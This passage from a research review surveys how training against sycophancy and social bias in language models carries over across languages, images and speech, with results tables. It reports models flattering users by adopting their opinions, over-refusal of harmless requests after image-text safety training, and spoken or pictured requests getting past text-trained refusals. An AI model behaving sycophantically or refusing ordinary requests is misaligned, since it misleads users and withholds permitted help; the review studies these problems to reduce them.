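Accuracy on questions without hints changed by less than three points. The gains in resistance are solid for the open models but small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most hints before training. Other ways of using the same pairs could do harm. Preference tuning was the most effective method for the smallest model but reduced Gemini's resistance from 86% to 73%. Fine-tuning Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study cut its ordinary accuracy from 90% to 66%. A data set of fixed answers can therefore become harmful as models improve, even if the rule it teaches is still correct.

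These tests used new questions but a familiar cue. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a suggested answer and a less familiar cue on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They compared the two existing methods with two new ones. The first new method matches the model's attention, or how much it draws on each earlier word. The second matches activations inside the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately.

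The three methods that match internal states almost removed the effect of suggesting a wrong answer on MMLU questions. Averaged over the models, 3% of the effect remained after matching the main activations, 8.5% after matching attention and 10% after matching the feed-forward layers, compared with 95% after matching outputs. The poor performance of output matching conflicts with the results of Irpan and colleagues, where it did as well as matching activations, and with the 86% reduction in GPT-3.5. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Gautam and colleagues made one pass over 4,000 prompts and updated only a small LoRA add-on, while Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method. Output matching may need more training than it got in the first set-up.

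The less familiar cue came from opinion questions in which the prompt reveals the user's views. Researchers at Anthropic published these questions, and Wei and colleagues had taken their survey questions from the same research. A model with no sycophancy would side with the user on 50% of the questions. Before training, the five models did so on 88% to 94%. After training that matched internal states, the range was 74% to 90%. Training that matched outputs left four of the models at 83% to 93%, but brought Gemma 3 27B from 92% to 46%. Gautam and colleagues list this benchmark among the problems that resist all current consistency methods. The Gemma result is an exception that should be checked with a second training run.

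So the methods that nearly eliminated the effect of a suggested answer did little to reduce the effect of an opinion in a different format. Studying the models' internals didn't reveal a more general fix, either. The three internal methods changed Gemma 3 4B in much the same way. Copying the activations at a single layer from a trained model into the original made the original answer correctly on 78% of the questions where only the trained model had resisted the hint. The correction was therefore quite compact, but it could still be specific to one kind of cue.

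### Implied opinions and free-form answers

Users often imply an opinion without stating it. In some of the opinion questions, the user's biography reveals a political outlook from which the model can infer their opinion. The small improvements on these questions suggest that training on explicit opinions doesn't generalize well to implied ones.

The questions may also measure confusion about whose opinion is wanted, not just sycophancy. Chua and colleagues decided against using them because models that reasoned aloud often explained that they were answering from the user's perspective. In one example, GPT-3.5 inferred from the user's message that "the individual agrees with the claim" and chose "Agree". A model that does this has misunderstood the question, and training it to ignore opinions isn't the obvious remedy. Some of the apparent sycophancy that remained after consistency training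 could be this kind of confusion.

"Are you sure?" is a clearer example of an indirect cue because it expresses doubt without favoring any option. Its effect in GPT-3.5 fell from 50% to 17% after training on explicit suggestions, compared with 39% for the control. A later section covers the separate case of long arguments with a persistent user.

There is less evidence about free-form answers, because almost all these tests end in a choice between options. The closest is the written reasoning in the study by Chua and colleagues, although each response still had to choose one of the listed options. They reviewed 971 responses by hand, looking for coherent reasoning that argued for the wrong answer the cue had favored. Such responses made up 27.2% of the original model's output, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% after consistency training. Training on bare answers also reduced the effect of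 cues absent from training by 30% when the model later wrote out its reasoning, compared with 38% when the training data included reasoning.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which adjusted a small part of Gemma 2 to reduce sycophancy, comes somewhat closer to ordinary use because its tests included open-ended sycophancy. Its results were inconsistent, and one version of the method did better on these tests in the 9-billion-parameter model but worse in the 2-billion one. A developer can't learn much from any of this about whether a model trained on multiple-choice hints will give an honest opinion of a user's business plan.

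### When the user is right

A user's opinion can be evidence about whether a claim is true, even though it doesn't affect the truth. Suppose a model is 60% confident that a claim is true, and a user who is right about such claims 80% of the time says it is false. If the model's and user's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives odds of 0.6 × 0.2 to 0.4 × 0.8 that the claim is true, or a 27% chance, so the model should change its answer. If the model had started at 99% confidence, the chance would still be 96%, and it should keep its answer. Full invariance to the user's opinion is therefore the right target only when the opinion carries no information or the model is already nearly certain.

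The training data in these studies contains few or no examples of justified changes of mind. The filter used by Wei and colleagues removes every claim that the model misjudges on its own, so no user in the remaining data ever corrects a mistake. Consistency training can even teach the model to reject a correction, because when the model's first answer is wrong and the random hint is right, the training target is still the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 answered only 59% of the questions correctly in one of Chua and colleagues' training sources, so this must have happened fairly often. Irpan and colleagues describe a version in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, which could also teach a model to distrust whatever the user suggests.

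The main tests can't detect this problem because they also use only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would score as well as one that rejected only the wrong ones. Chua and colleagues did find one sign of over-correction, in tasks that mostly require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a sequence with its errors intact. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. They suggest that the model had begun to ignore instructions that looked misleading. Performance on a general test of instruction-following did not decline.

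*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. On half of the questions, the model started with a wrong answer and the user or source supplied the right one. The two rates were positively correlated, both across models and across methods for reducing sycophancy. A method that makes a model less willing to follow users therefore tends to make it less willing to follow reliable sources, so a lower sycophancy score may partly reflect a general reluctance to change answers.

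*Recalling Too Well* (2026) studied models with a memory of earlier conversations. When the stored information was correct, models that had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The same reliance on memory also led them to adopt users' mistakes. Some researchers call it "progressive sycophancy" when a model follows a user to the right answer, but *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) points out that this may just be appropriate updating, in which case counting it as a fault would reward models for keeping wrong answers.

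A model can resist wrong suggestions and still accept many right ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve how models reason about a user's claim. It then took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and had the user suggest an answer. After training, Mistral accepted 64.8% of valid corrections, Llama 2 accepted 72.1% and Qwen accepted 79.6%. The rates for Mistral and Qwen were the highest of any method in the comparison. Llama 2 accepted slightly more corrections with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (75.2%), but it was then poor at resisting wrong suggestions. Templates that vary only the user's opinion give a model no practice in telling right suggestions from wrong ones. To provide that practice, the data would also need examples in which the user offers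 a good reason and the right response is to change the answer.

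## From English to other languages

Nearly all the training data described so far is in English, the language in which developers have the most text, word lists and tests. A developer whose model serves people in many languages can either train in English and rely on the correction carrying over, or produce similar data in each language. The correction often carries over in part, but much better for some kinds of training than others. Producing the data in other languages requires more than translating a word list.

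### Swapping words where grammar marks gender

In Spanish, a skilled male engineer is "el ingeniero experto". A program that changes only the noun to its feminine form produces "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical because the article and adjective must agree with the noun. The correct phrase is "la ingeniera experta". Agreement rules also differ between languages; for example, Hebrew verbs change with gender, unlike Spanish verbs.

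Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that repairs the rest of the sentence in four steps:

1. Analyze the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, its grammatical label (such as masculine singular) and the word it depends on.
2. Change the gender label of a noun that refers to a person.
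3. Work out which other labels have to change.
4. Write each word in the form that its new label requires.

The third step uses a probability model. If the words have labels m₁, m₂, and so on, the probability of the whole set is proportional to

∏ᵢ φ(mᵢ) × ∏₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ).

The second product covers every pair of grammatically linked words, and ψ is large when the two words' labels agree as the language requires. The program learns ψ from sentences with annotated grammar. The factor φ equals α (a number above 1) if a word keeps its original label and 1 if the label changes. A larger α makes the program change fewer words.

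The program wrote about 90% of the other words correctly in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, but these figures are high partly because most words in a sentence don't need to change. It found only 74% of the necessary label changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine and leave "escritor" masculine, because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

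Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on Wikipedia text in four languages, with and without the altered copies. The table shows the log-probabilities of three Spanish phrases about a good engineer. Values closer to zero mean that the model assigns the phrase a higher probability.

| Phrase | Original text | Plain swaps | Repaired swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| el ingeniero bueno (male) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
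| la ingeniera buena (female) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| el ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

Plain swaps made the ungrammatical phrase more likely than either correct one, and the difference between the male and female phrases stayed about the same. Repaired swaps reduced that difference from 3.7 to 2.0. Across many nouns and adjectives, they reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

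Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, avoided the repair step by swapping words in English and machine-translating the result into six Indian languages. The translation program handles agreement but makes its own mistakes. Hindi verbs are gendered, so the test template "[PERSON] likes to [BLANK]" needs one frame for men and another for women. The Hindi frame therefore reveals the person's gender too, whereas only the filler does in English.

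### Augmentation in English only

Vashishtha and colleagues measured how often a model's suggestions for a blank depended on whether the sentence had a man's or a woman's name, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They trained XLM-R, a small multilingual model, on gender-swapped English sentences. Its score fell from 0.78 to 0.61 in English, but its average for six Indian languages fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, and its Hindi score stayed at 0.83. IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, scored 0.70 in English before and after the same training, so there was no English improvement to transfer to other languages.

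Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found a similar pattern with XLM-R. Their bias score resembles the counterfactual gap, since it averages the difference between a model's scores for a stereotyped sentence and its altered copy. English augmentation reduced the bias score by 12.7% in English, 6.3% in Russian, 5.3% in Chinese, 5.1% in Indonesian and 3.9% in Thai. The reductions in the other languages were 30% to 50% as large as the English reduction, which was itself modest.

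Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) had less success with multilingual BERT in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*. The scores below are distances from the unbiased stereotype score of 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion. All the training data was English.

| Test language | Before | Augmentation | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 13.4 | 7.8 |
| French | 11.1 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
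| German | 9.3 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 16.8 | 15.1 |

Augmentation made the score worse in every language except Dutch, where bias was highest to begin with. Reusens and colleagues attribute many of the poor results to overcompensation, in which a model that slightly favored stereotyped sentences comes to favor the altered ones. Each test used samples of only 40 sentence pairs, so a single pair could change a sample's score by 2.5 points, and the smaller differences in the table mean little.

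SentenceDebias did better in both studies. It compares the model's internal representations of sentences that differ in the attribute, finds the main direction in which they differ, and removes it from the model's final representations. Zhou and Lu computed the direction from English text alone, and removing it reduced bias by 22% in English and by 23% to 38% in the other four languages. They suggest that the languages share much of this direction. If so, the limited effect of augmentation doesn't show that each language has a separate bias, because training on English sentences may have mostly changed how the model handles English and left much of the shared part in place.

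### Preference tuning against toxicity

The strongest evidence that English training can carry over to other languages comes from work on toxic text. That work aims to make the model avoid insults and threats whatever the prompt. This differs from teaching it to ignore a detail, but the training can have the same problem of narrow coverage.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tuned models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the preferred answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language that were designed to provoke toxic text, and generated 25 short continuations per prompt. The toxicity columns show how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language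 model, so a higher value suggests less fluent writing.

| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

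These effects are much larger than any from English augmentation. The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only small add-ons to their weights. Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%. But the larger BLOOM model kept its general knowledge, and its scores on three benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than one point.

### Features that languages share

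Li and colleagues also looked for the reason inside mGPT, whose feed-forward layers contain 196,608 neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the text and, when active, makes certain words more likely. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic English comments from the model's internal state, then picked the 100 neurons whose output best matched what the classifier had learned. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

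Several of the 36 promoted related words in many languages at once. One raised the probability of sexual words in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Artificially reducing the activity of all 36 lowered average toxicity over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Increasing the activity of just four caused harmless openings such as "I want to" to lead to obscene text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

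English preference tuning made the same neurons less active in every language. This could reduce toxicity in Korean because the model partly relied on those neurons to produce toxic Korean. In the earlier toy model, this corresponds to a high r, the weight of the part that languages share, and so to a low 1 − r, the gap that no amount of English data can remove.

If shared representations explain the transfer, it should be strongest for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity with sentence retrieval, which tests whether a sentence's internal representation is enough to pick out its English translation from a set of 200. In mGPT, the correlation between retrieval accuracy and the percentage reduction in toxicity was 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages, including Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, had the highest accuracy and the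 largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions, and mGPT's training data contained less text in these four languages than in the other 13.

A developer can run this retrieval test before any training, but it may not work for every model. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) found the expected relationship in two versions of Gemma 2, but in Aya Expanse, languages closer to English by a similar measure benefited less.

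### Lower toxicity, in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues report less favorable results on the side effects of the transfer. They evaluated seven chat models in 20 languages and dropped three that often failed to write in the language of the prompt even before training. Llama 3, for example, answered non-English prompts in the same language only 15% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned the other four, Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on English data.

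Training on the same English preference data that Li and colleagues had used reduced toxicity in all four models. Toxicity here is the average score, from 0 to 1, of the most toxic of 25 continuations, counting only those in the prompt's language. Outside English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in Aya 23, from 0.47 to 0.28 in Aya Expanse and from 0.54 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, but only from just under 0.5 to 0.44 in Gemma 2. Ordinary fine-tuning on 95,000 non-toxic English comments made all four models more toxic. So did fine-tuning on only the non-toxic continuations from the preference data, which suggests that the training needs examples of what to avoid as well as what to write.

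The successful training damaged the models' use of other languages. Llama 3.1 switched languages more often. In one example, its continuation of a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was in a different language. The Aya models kept to the prompt's language but wrote less fluently. According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, at least one measure of language quality got worse whenever a correction carried over to another language. A developer who tested only in English would have missed the switching, because it didn't happen with English prompts.

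The amount of pretraining data in a language predicted the benefit better than the language's similarity to English did. For the Gemma and Llama models, toxicity fell more in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.60 in magnitude. The Aya models, which were deliberately trained to be multilingual, showed no significant relationship. For bias, only one model showed a significant relationship, although the test covered just a few languages. Dutch is closely related to English but had a relatively small reduction in toxicity, perhaps because the models were trained on less Dutch than German or French.

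To reduce bias, Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human rewrites that Qian and colleagues had collected, which vary gender, race and age. Bias fell on all three tests in nearly all cases, in English and in other languages. The results were better than those from the small models with English word swaps. The richer rewrites may have helped, but the models and tests also differed.

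The types of bias that improved are harder to explain. In English, Llama 3.1 improved on a question-answering test only for age and gender, both of which the training data covered. In Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, it also improved on most of the types that the data didn't cover. On another test, bias about religion, which the training data didn't cover, fell only in English and Spanish.

It would be surprising if English examples taught a broader rule in Dutch than in English. A simpler explanation is that the training also made the models worse at other languages. If a model understands less of a sentence, its output may depend less on the group mentioned. Similarly, Qwen 2.5 had a bias score of 13.0 in Thai and 26.4 in Chinese, and Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to poor comprehension. The question-answering test partly controls for this by counting only questions that the model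 can answer when ordinary names replace the groups. The other two bias tests, which compare sentence probabilities, have no such check. A lower bias score in another language is therefore weak evidence of a taught invariance unless the model's ability in that language has not declined.

### Refusals and recent models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to carry over to other languages less well than training it not to write toxic text. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which refusal transferred poorly, even to Chinese. One plausible reason is that the two kinds of training act on different parts of the model. A model can avoid toxic words by suppressing neurons that promote them in many languages, but it can refuse only if it recognizes a harmful request in the language of the prompt.

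Recent commercial models show large differences between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 matched English and Swahili prompts about demographic groups. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. On some types of bias, the rate of stereotyped answers differed by up to 12 percentage points between the languages. Gemini's answers were neutral in tone twice as often in Swahili as in English. With both models, the English and Swahili answers were dissimilar in meaning for more than 55% of prompt pairs.

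The refusals are consistent with GPT-5.2 having learned to refuse in response to English wording. But the researchers audited finished products and couldn't compare versions with different training, so other causes are possible. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), another audit, found larger gender biases outside English and lists three explanations it can't rule out. Alignment training may be mostly in English, the pretraining text may reflect Western associations, or models may apply associations learned from English to every language. If the first explanation is right, more alignment data in other languages should help, but under the other two, that data would have to overcome associations learned in pretraining.

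### When examples in the target language help

Vashishtha and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of English data with data in the target language. Their training data came from 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences about Indian subjects, with gendered words and names swapped, and from translations of these sentences into the six Indian languages. The table shows average bias in those languages, where lower is better.

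| Language of the training data | XLM-R | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| English | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The test language | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| The test language and English | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All six Indian languages | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Training on data in the test language alone worked hardly better than training on English data. Combining the two worked much better in XLM-R, where bias in Marathi fell from 0.86 to 0.69, compared with 0.83 after training on English alone. Training on all six Indian languages gave the lowest average bias in both models and also reduced XLM-R's bias in English from 0.78 to 0.73. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that training in one language helps reduce bias in culturally similar ones. However, the combined sets also contained more sentences, which may account for part of the gain.

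Mixing languages doesn't always help. *Multiple-Debias* compared single-language and multilingual gender swaps on German, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. In multilingual BERT, the average distance from the ideal score was 4.7 before training, 10.0 after single-language augmentation and 4.9 after multilingual augmentation. In XLM-R, single-language data reduced the distance from 7.0 to 3.2, while multilingual data reduced it only to 4.7. The worst result was for Spanish in multilingual BERT, where single-language augmentation increased the distance from 4.3 to 22.8. Agreement errors may have contributed, since the method swaps listed words and the paper doesn't describe repairing grammatical agreement. But XLM-R's distance in Spanish fell from 8.6 to 0.3, so agreement errors can't be the whole explanation.

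Other evidence comes from a related task. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had language models edit sentences just enough to change their correct label, for example from "travel" to "health", then trained multilingual BERT on the originals and the edited copies. This teaches a model which details matter rather than which to ignore, as bias training does, so the results are only indirect evidence about invariance.

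One task in the study was to judge whether one sentence implies another. Adding English copies to English training data raised accuracy in English by 1.2 to 3.0 points, depending on which of three models had written the copies. With all three models, it lowered accuracy in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, by as much as 5.1 points. When the originals and copies covered all six languages in the study, the copies raised accuracy in English, Arabic, German and Spanish with all three models, and in Hindi with two. On the other task, identifying a sentence's topic, multilingual copies reliably helped only in English and Spanish.

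Results in Swahili got worse with multilingual copies in both tasks, and the low quality of the copies is a likely cause. The edits were supposed to change the label, but with Llama 3.3 70B on the first task, they changed a classifier's prediction 51% of the time in English and only 34% in Swahili. The models also sometimes returned the original sentence or wrote in the wrong language. An edit that fails to change the meaning still receives the new label, so the classifier trains on a wrong label.

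Fine-tuning on a few hundred sentences in one language can change a model's behavior in others, sometimes for the worse. In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aya Expanse on 300 non-toxic sentences from one language at a time. Average toxicity across the test languages was 23.1 points out of 100 before training. It fell by 10.4 points after training on Spanish and 9.3 after German, but rose by 2.0 after English, 8.2 after Chinese and 9.6 after Hindi. Training on Hindi raised toxicity in Hindi itself by 12.7 points. Like the English comments that backfired for Neplenbroek and colleagues, these training sets contained only clean text, with no toxic continuations for the model to learn to avoid.

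A modest amount of target-language data is therefore most likely to help when the model already knows the language fairly well, the examples contain the contrast it needs to learn, and the training data also includes English or related languages. For XLM-R, 20,000 machine-translated sentences per language were enough to make a clear difference. In languages that models write badly, such as Swahili in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a developer would need people to write or check the examples, because the model generating them has the same weakness the examples are meant to correct.

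## From text to images and speech

A photograph or a voice can convey someone's gender, race or accent without words. A correction taught through word swaps must therefore generalize further to work on pictures and recordings than to work in another language. Safety training on text often carries over to pictures, although the tests that produced the strongest results also described the danger in text. There is little direct evidence on social bias, and even less on speech.

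### How a picture or a recording enters the model

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe the usual design. An encoder V turns the image x_I into a list of numbers, a projection P converts that list into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model L reads the result together with the vectors for the text, e_T:

e_I = V(x_I), e_IT = P(e_I), y = L(e_T, e_IT).

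Speech models have a similar design, with a speech encoder instead of an image encoder.

Suppose a developer has used gender-swapped sentences to train a model to ignore the word "she" when it assesses job applicants. The next application includes a photograph or a voice message but never uses the word "she". If the training mostly made the vectors for "he" and "she" alike, as in the toxicity classifier of Garg and colleagues, the correction doesn't apply to the photograph. If the training changed how later layers use information about gender, the correction may still work, provided the vectors computed from the photograph carry that information in a form similar to text. Tests on written applications can't show which of these changes the training made.

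Adding a picture can also change a model's bias in ways unrelated to what the picture shows. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) gave models the same written prompts with a full image, a blank image or no image. Bias was mostly in the same direction with a full image and with no image. But on one measure, the blank image made every model favor men, which reversed the bias that four of them, including GPT-4o, showed in the other two conditions.

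### Safety training on text, tested on pictures

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads images, on text-only requests. Their loss made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. They updated only the language model and froze the image encoder and projection. Harmful answers fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of requests that combined images and text, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another. When they used the same method with image-text training data, the rates fell only to 28.5% and 21.0%, so they concluded that collecting images for this training brought no benefit.

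*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in the tests behind such results. In four common test sets, nearly every image-text pair that a safety classifier flagged as harmful was also judged harmful from its text alone. For example, a picture of gambling came with a question about an "online gambling site", so a model could refuse correctly without using the picture. On two of these sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely 96.4% and 99.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on text, compared with 96.6% and 99.9% for the best image-text method.

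They then built a test of 2,241 pairs in which the wording is harmless and the danger appears only in the picture. One pair combines a question about getting fast results with "this equipment" and a picture of drugs and syringes. LLaVA responded safely to about 14% of these pairs after text training, and to nearly 10 percentage points more after image-text training. Text training had taught the model to recognize dangerous wording, but it still missed most of the dangerous pictures after either kind of training.

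Hu and colleagues also tried the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, but it made the model repeat itself and score zero on two tests of general ability. Some of the model's apparent safety therefore came from being unable to answer anything. Other kinds of text training didn't cause this collapse.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer in both directions, using three models that connect images to language in different ways. After the models were trained on text, the rate of harmful answers to image prompts fell below 0.5% in all three. However, these images were pictures of written requests, so the result mainly concerns a model's ability to read and is weaker evidence about photographs.

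For the reverse direction, they trained on harmful image prompts and tested on 72 written requests about the same topics. The table shows how often a safety classifier judged the answers given after training to be harmful.

| Model | How the image reaches the language model | Harmful answers to text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | A small network converts it into word-like vectors | 13.9% |
| IDEFICS | Added layers throughout the language model consult it | 9.7% |
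| InstructBLIP | A module compresses it into 32 vectors | 2.8% |

LLaVA had started at 36.1%, so more than a third of the problem remained in text, although training had almost eliminated it for images. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences to how tightly each design couples the two media. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models and their encoders also differ.

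Updating only part of each model reduced the remaining harmful answers to 1.4% in LLaVA and zero in the other two. That part was chosen by using about 50 written requests to estimate which components most affected behavior in text, but the training examples still contained images. A sample from the other medium can therefore be useful even if it is too small to train on.

Safe behavior can also fail to carry over from one image task to another. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of unsafe questions about an image, but only 9.7% of unsafe requests to locate something in an image. Fine-tuning on both kinds of request raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. However, *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which image-text safety training made models refuse harmless requests too.

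### From written descriptions to photographs of people

The closest social-bias experiment to the "she" example uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. In *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used written descriptions instead of training photographs. One task was to judge whether a celebrity had blond hair. Women make up more than 94% of the blond examples in the usual training photographs, so a classifier can learn to use gender as a cue.

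The researchers had GPT-4o describe each attribute separately, then combined the descriptions so that every pairing of hair color and gender was equally common. They trained a short prompt on 10,000 descriptions and left CLIP itself unchanged. At test time, they used photographs instead of descriptions.

The simplest version did poorly on photographs. The descriptions contained the class names, so the prompt could succeed by matching words, and gender interfered less than it would in a picture. Training the prompt to identify hair color and gender together reduced this problem. The improved method outperformed other methods that used no training images and roughly matched some that did. The researchers still used labeled photographs to decide when to stop training. CLIP is also a favorable case because it was trained to align text with images.

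In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) asked which part of a model needs correcting. They fine-tuned CLIP on photographs and captions of celebrities who didn't fit gender stereotypes, updating the text encoder, the image encoder or both. They then tested it on VisoGender, a set of 690 real photographs of people in 23 occupations, and measured the gap between men and women in how often CLIP identified the person's gender correctly.

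| Part of CLIP trained | Gap, one person in photo | Gap, two people in photo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Text encoder | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Image encoder | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Changing only the text encoder therefore affected results on photographs, but less than changing the image encoder did. In PaliGemma2, a captioning model, the text side contributed more of the bias. Neither result shows what text-only data can do, because the training included photographs throughout. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) notes that models like CLIP encode bias jointly in their image and text representations, so a developer may have to correct both.

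No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a chat model on written gender or race swaps alone and measures its bias on photographs. *Melange* (2026) turns scenarios from BBQ, a templated written test of social bias, into generated pictures, so a developer could train on the written scenarios and test on the pictures. This would change the medium but keep the situations the same.

### What a voice reveals

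A speaker's voice can convey gender in every sentence, whatever the words are. Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, trained three speech models on spoken bias questions. They updated only the language model, so the speech encoder passed on the same information about the speaker as before.

One of their two tests has 15 scenarios and 20 synthetic voices. In one example, a man's voice says he will be late, and the model must answer that the speaker is the nurse, that he is the doctor, or that it can't tell. The other test asks which of three continuations best fits what a speaker has said. The researchers trained separate versions of each model to prefer stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or neutral answers. The anti-stereotyped versions show how far a trained behavior generalizes, although their preference is not an invariance because the answer still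 depends on gender.

The trained models were nearly perfect on new voices in the same test, but transfer between tests was much weaker. After training on the first test, Qwen2-Audio's share of anti-stereotyped answers on the second went from 43% to 41% for women's voices and from 50% to 59% for men's. Training directly on the second test raised these shares to 99% and 100%. LLaMA-Omni, trained to give neutral answers on the first test, answered "None of the above" to more than 70% of questions in the second, apparently because it had learned to reject the options. The results for text were similar, in that new fillers in familiar frames were the easiest case.

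The researchers then asked the models for therapy-style advice, career advice, a promotion decision and a bedtime story. Training on multiple-choice questions changed some of these longer answers as intended, but inconsistently, and changed others in unintended ways. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study used only 20 synthetic voices and another AI model scored most of the answers.

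This study trained on speech, and no published experiment seems to have trained a speech model on written word swaps and then tested its bias on voices. Indirect evidence about safe behavior comes from models whose developers added speech to a language model that already refused harmful written requests. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that such models often accept spoken requests that they refuse in writing. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), SALMONN 7B's rate of non-refusal rose by 67% when requests were spoken. Adding speech usually involves further training, which may itself weaken refusals, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of switching from text to speech.

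Real recordings also contain cues, such as accent, that are hard to put in a word list. A developer can swap "he" for "she" in a sentence, but can't change a speaker's accent by swapping words. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much eight models' open-ended answers varied with the speaker's accent. On one task, where lower scores mean less bias, DeSTA scored 27.4 and the other seven models scored between 3.0 and 7.5.

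### Pictures that differ in one attribute

The alternative is to make altered copies in the medium itself. *SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) started with caption templates such as "A photo of a [RACE] [GENDER] [OCCUPATION]". It combined only four opening phrases with race and gender terms and 260 occupations to produce 54,080 captions. An image generator then drew matching sets of people, sharing parts of its computation across each set so that the pose and background stayed similar. Filtering 100 candidates per caption left 170,832 image-caption pairs.

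They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and asked it to retrieve pictures for neutral queries such as "a construction worker". For each group, the skew is

log(share of retrieved pictures / fair share),

and the bias score is the largest skew of any group. Zero means that every group gets its fair share.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures, new occupations (race and gender combined) | 1.02 | 0.77 |
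| Real photographs, VisoGender | 0.269 | 0.219 |
| Real photographs, PATA | 0.323 | 0.283 |

Training on generated pictures modestly reduced skew on real photographs, by 19% and 12%. Skew is measured on a logarithmic scale. As a plain ratio, the most over-represented group on VisoGender went from about 1.31 times its fair share to 1.24 times. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 59.3% to 55.4%.

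### When the model learns to spot the edit

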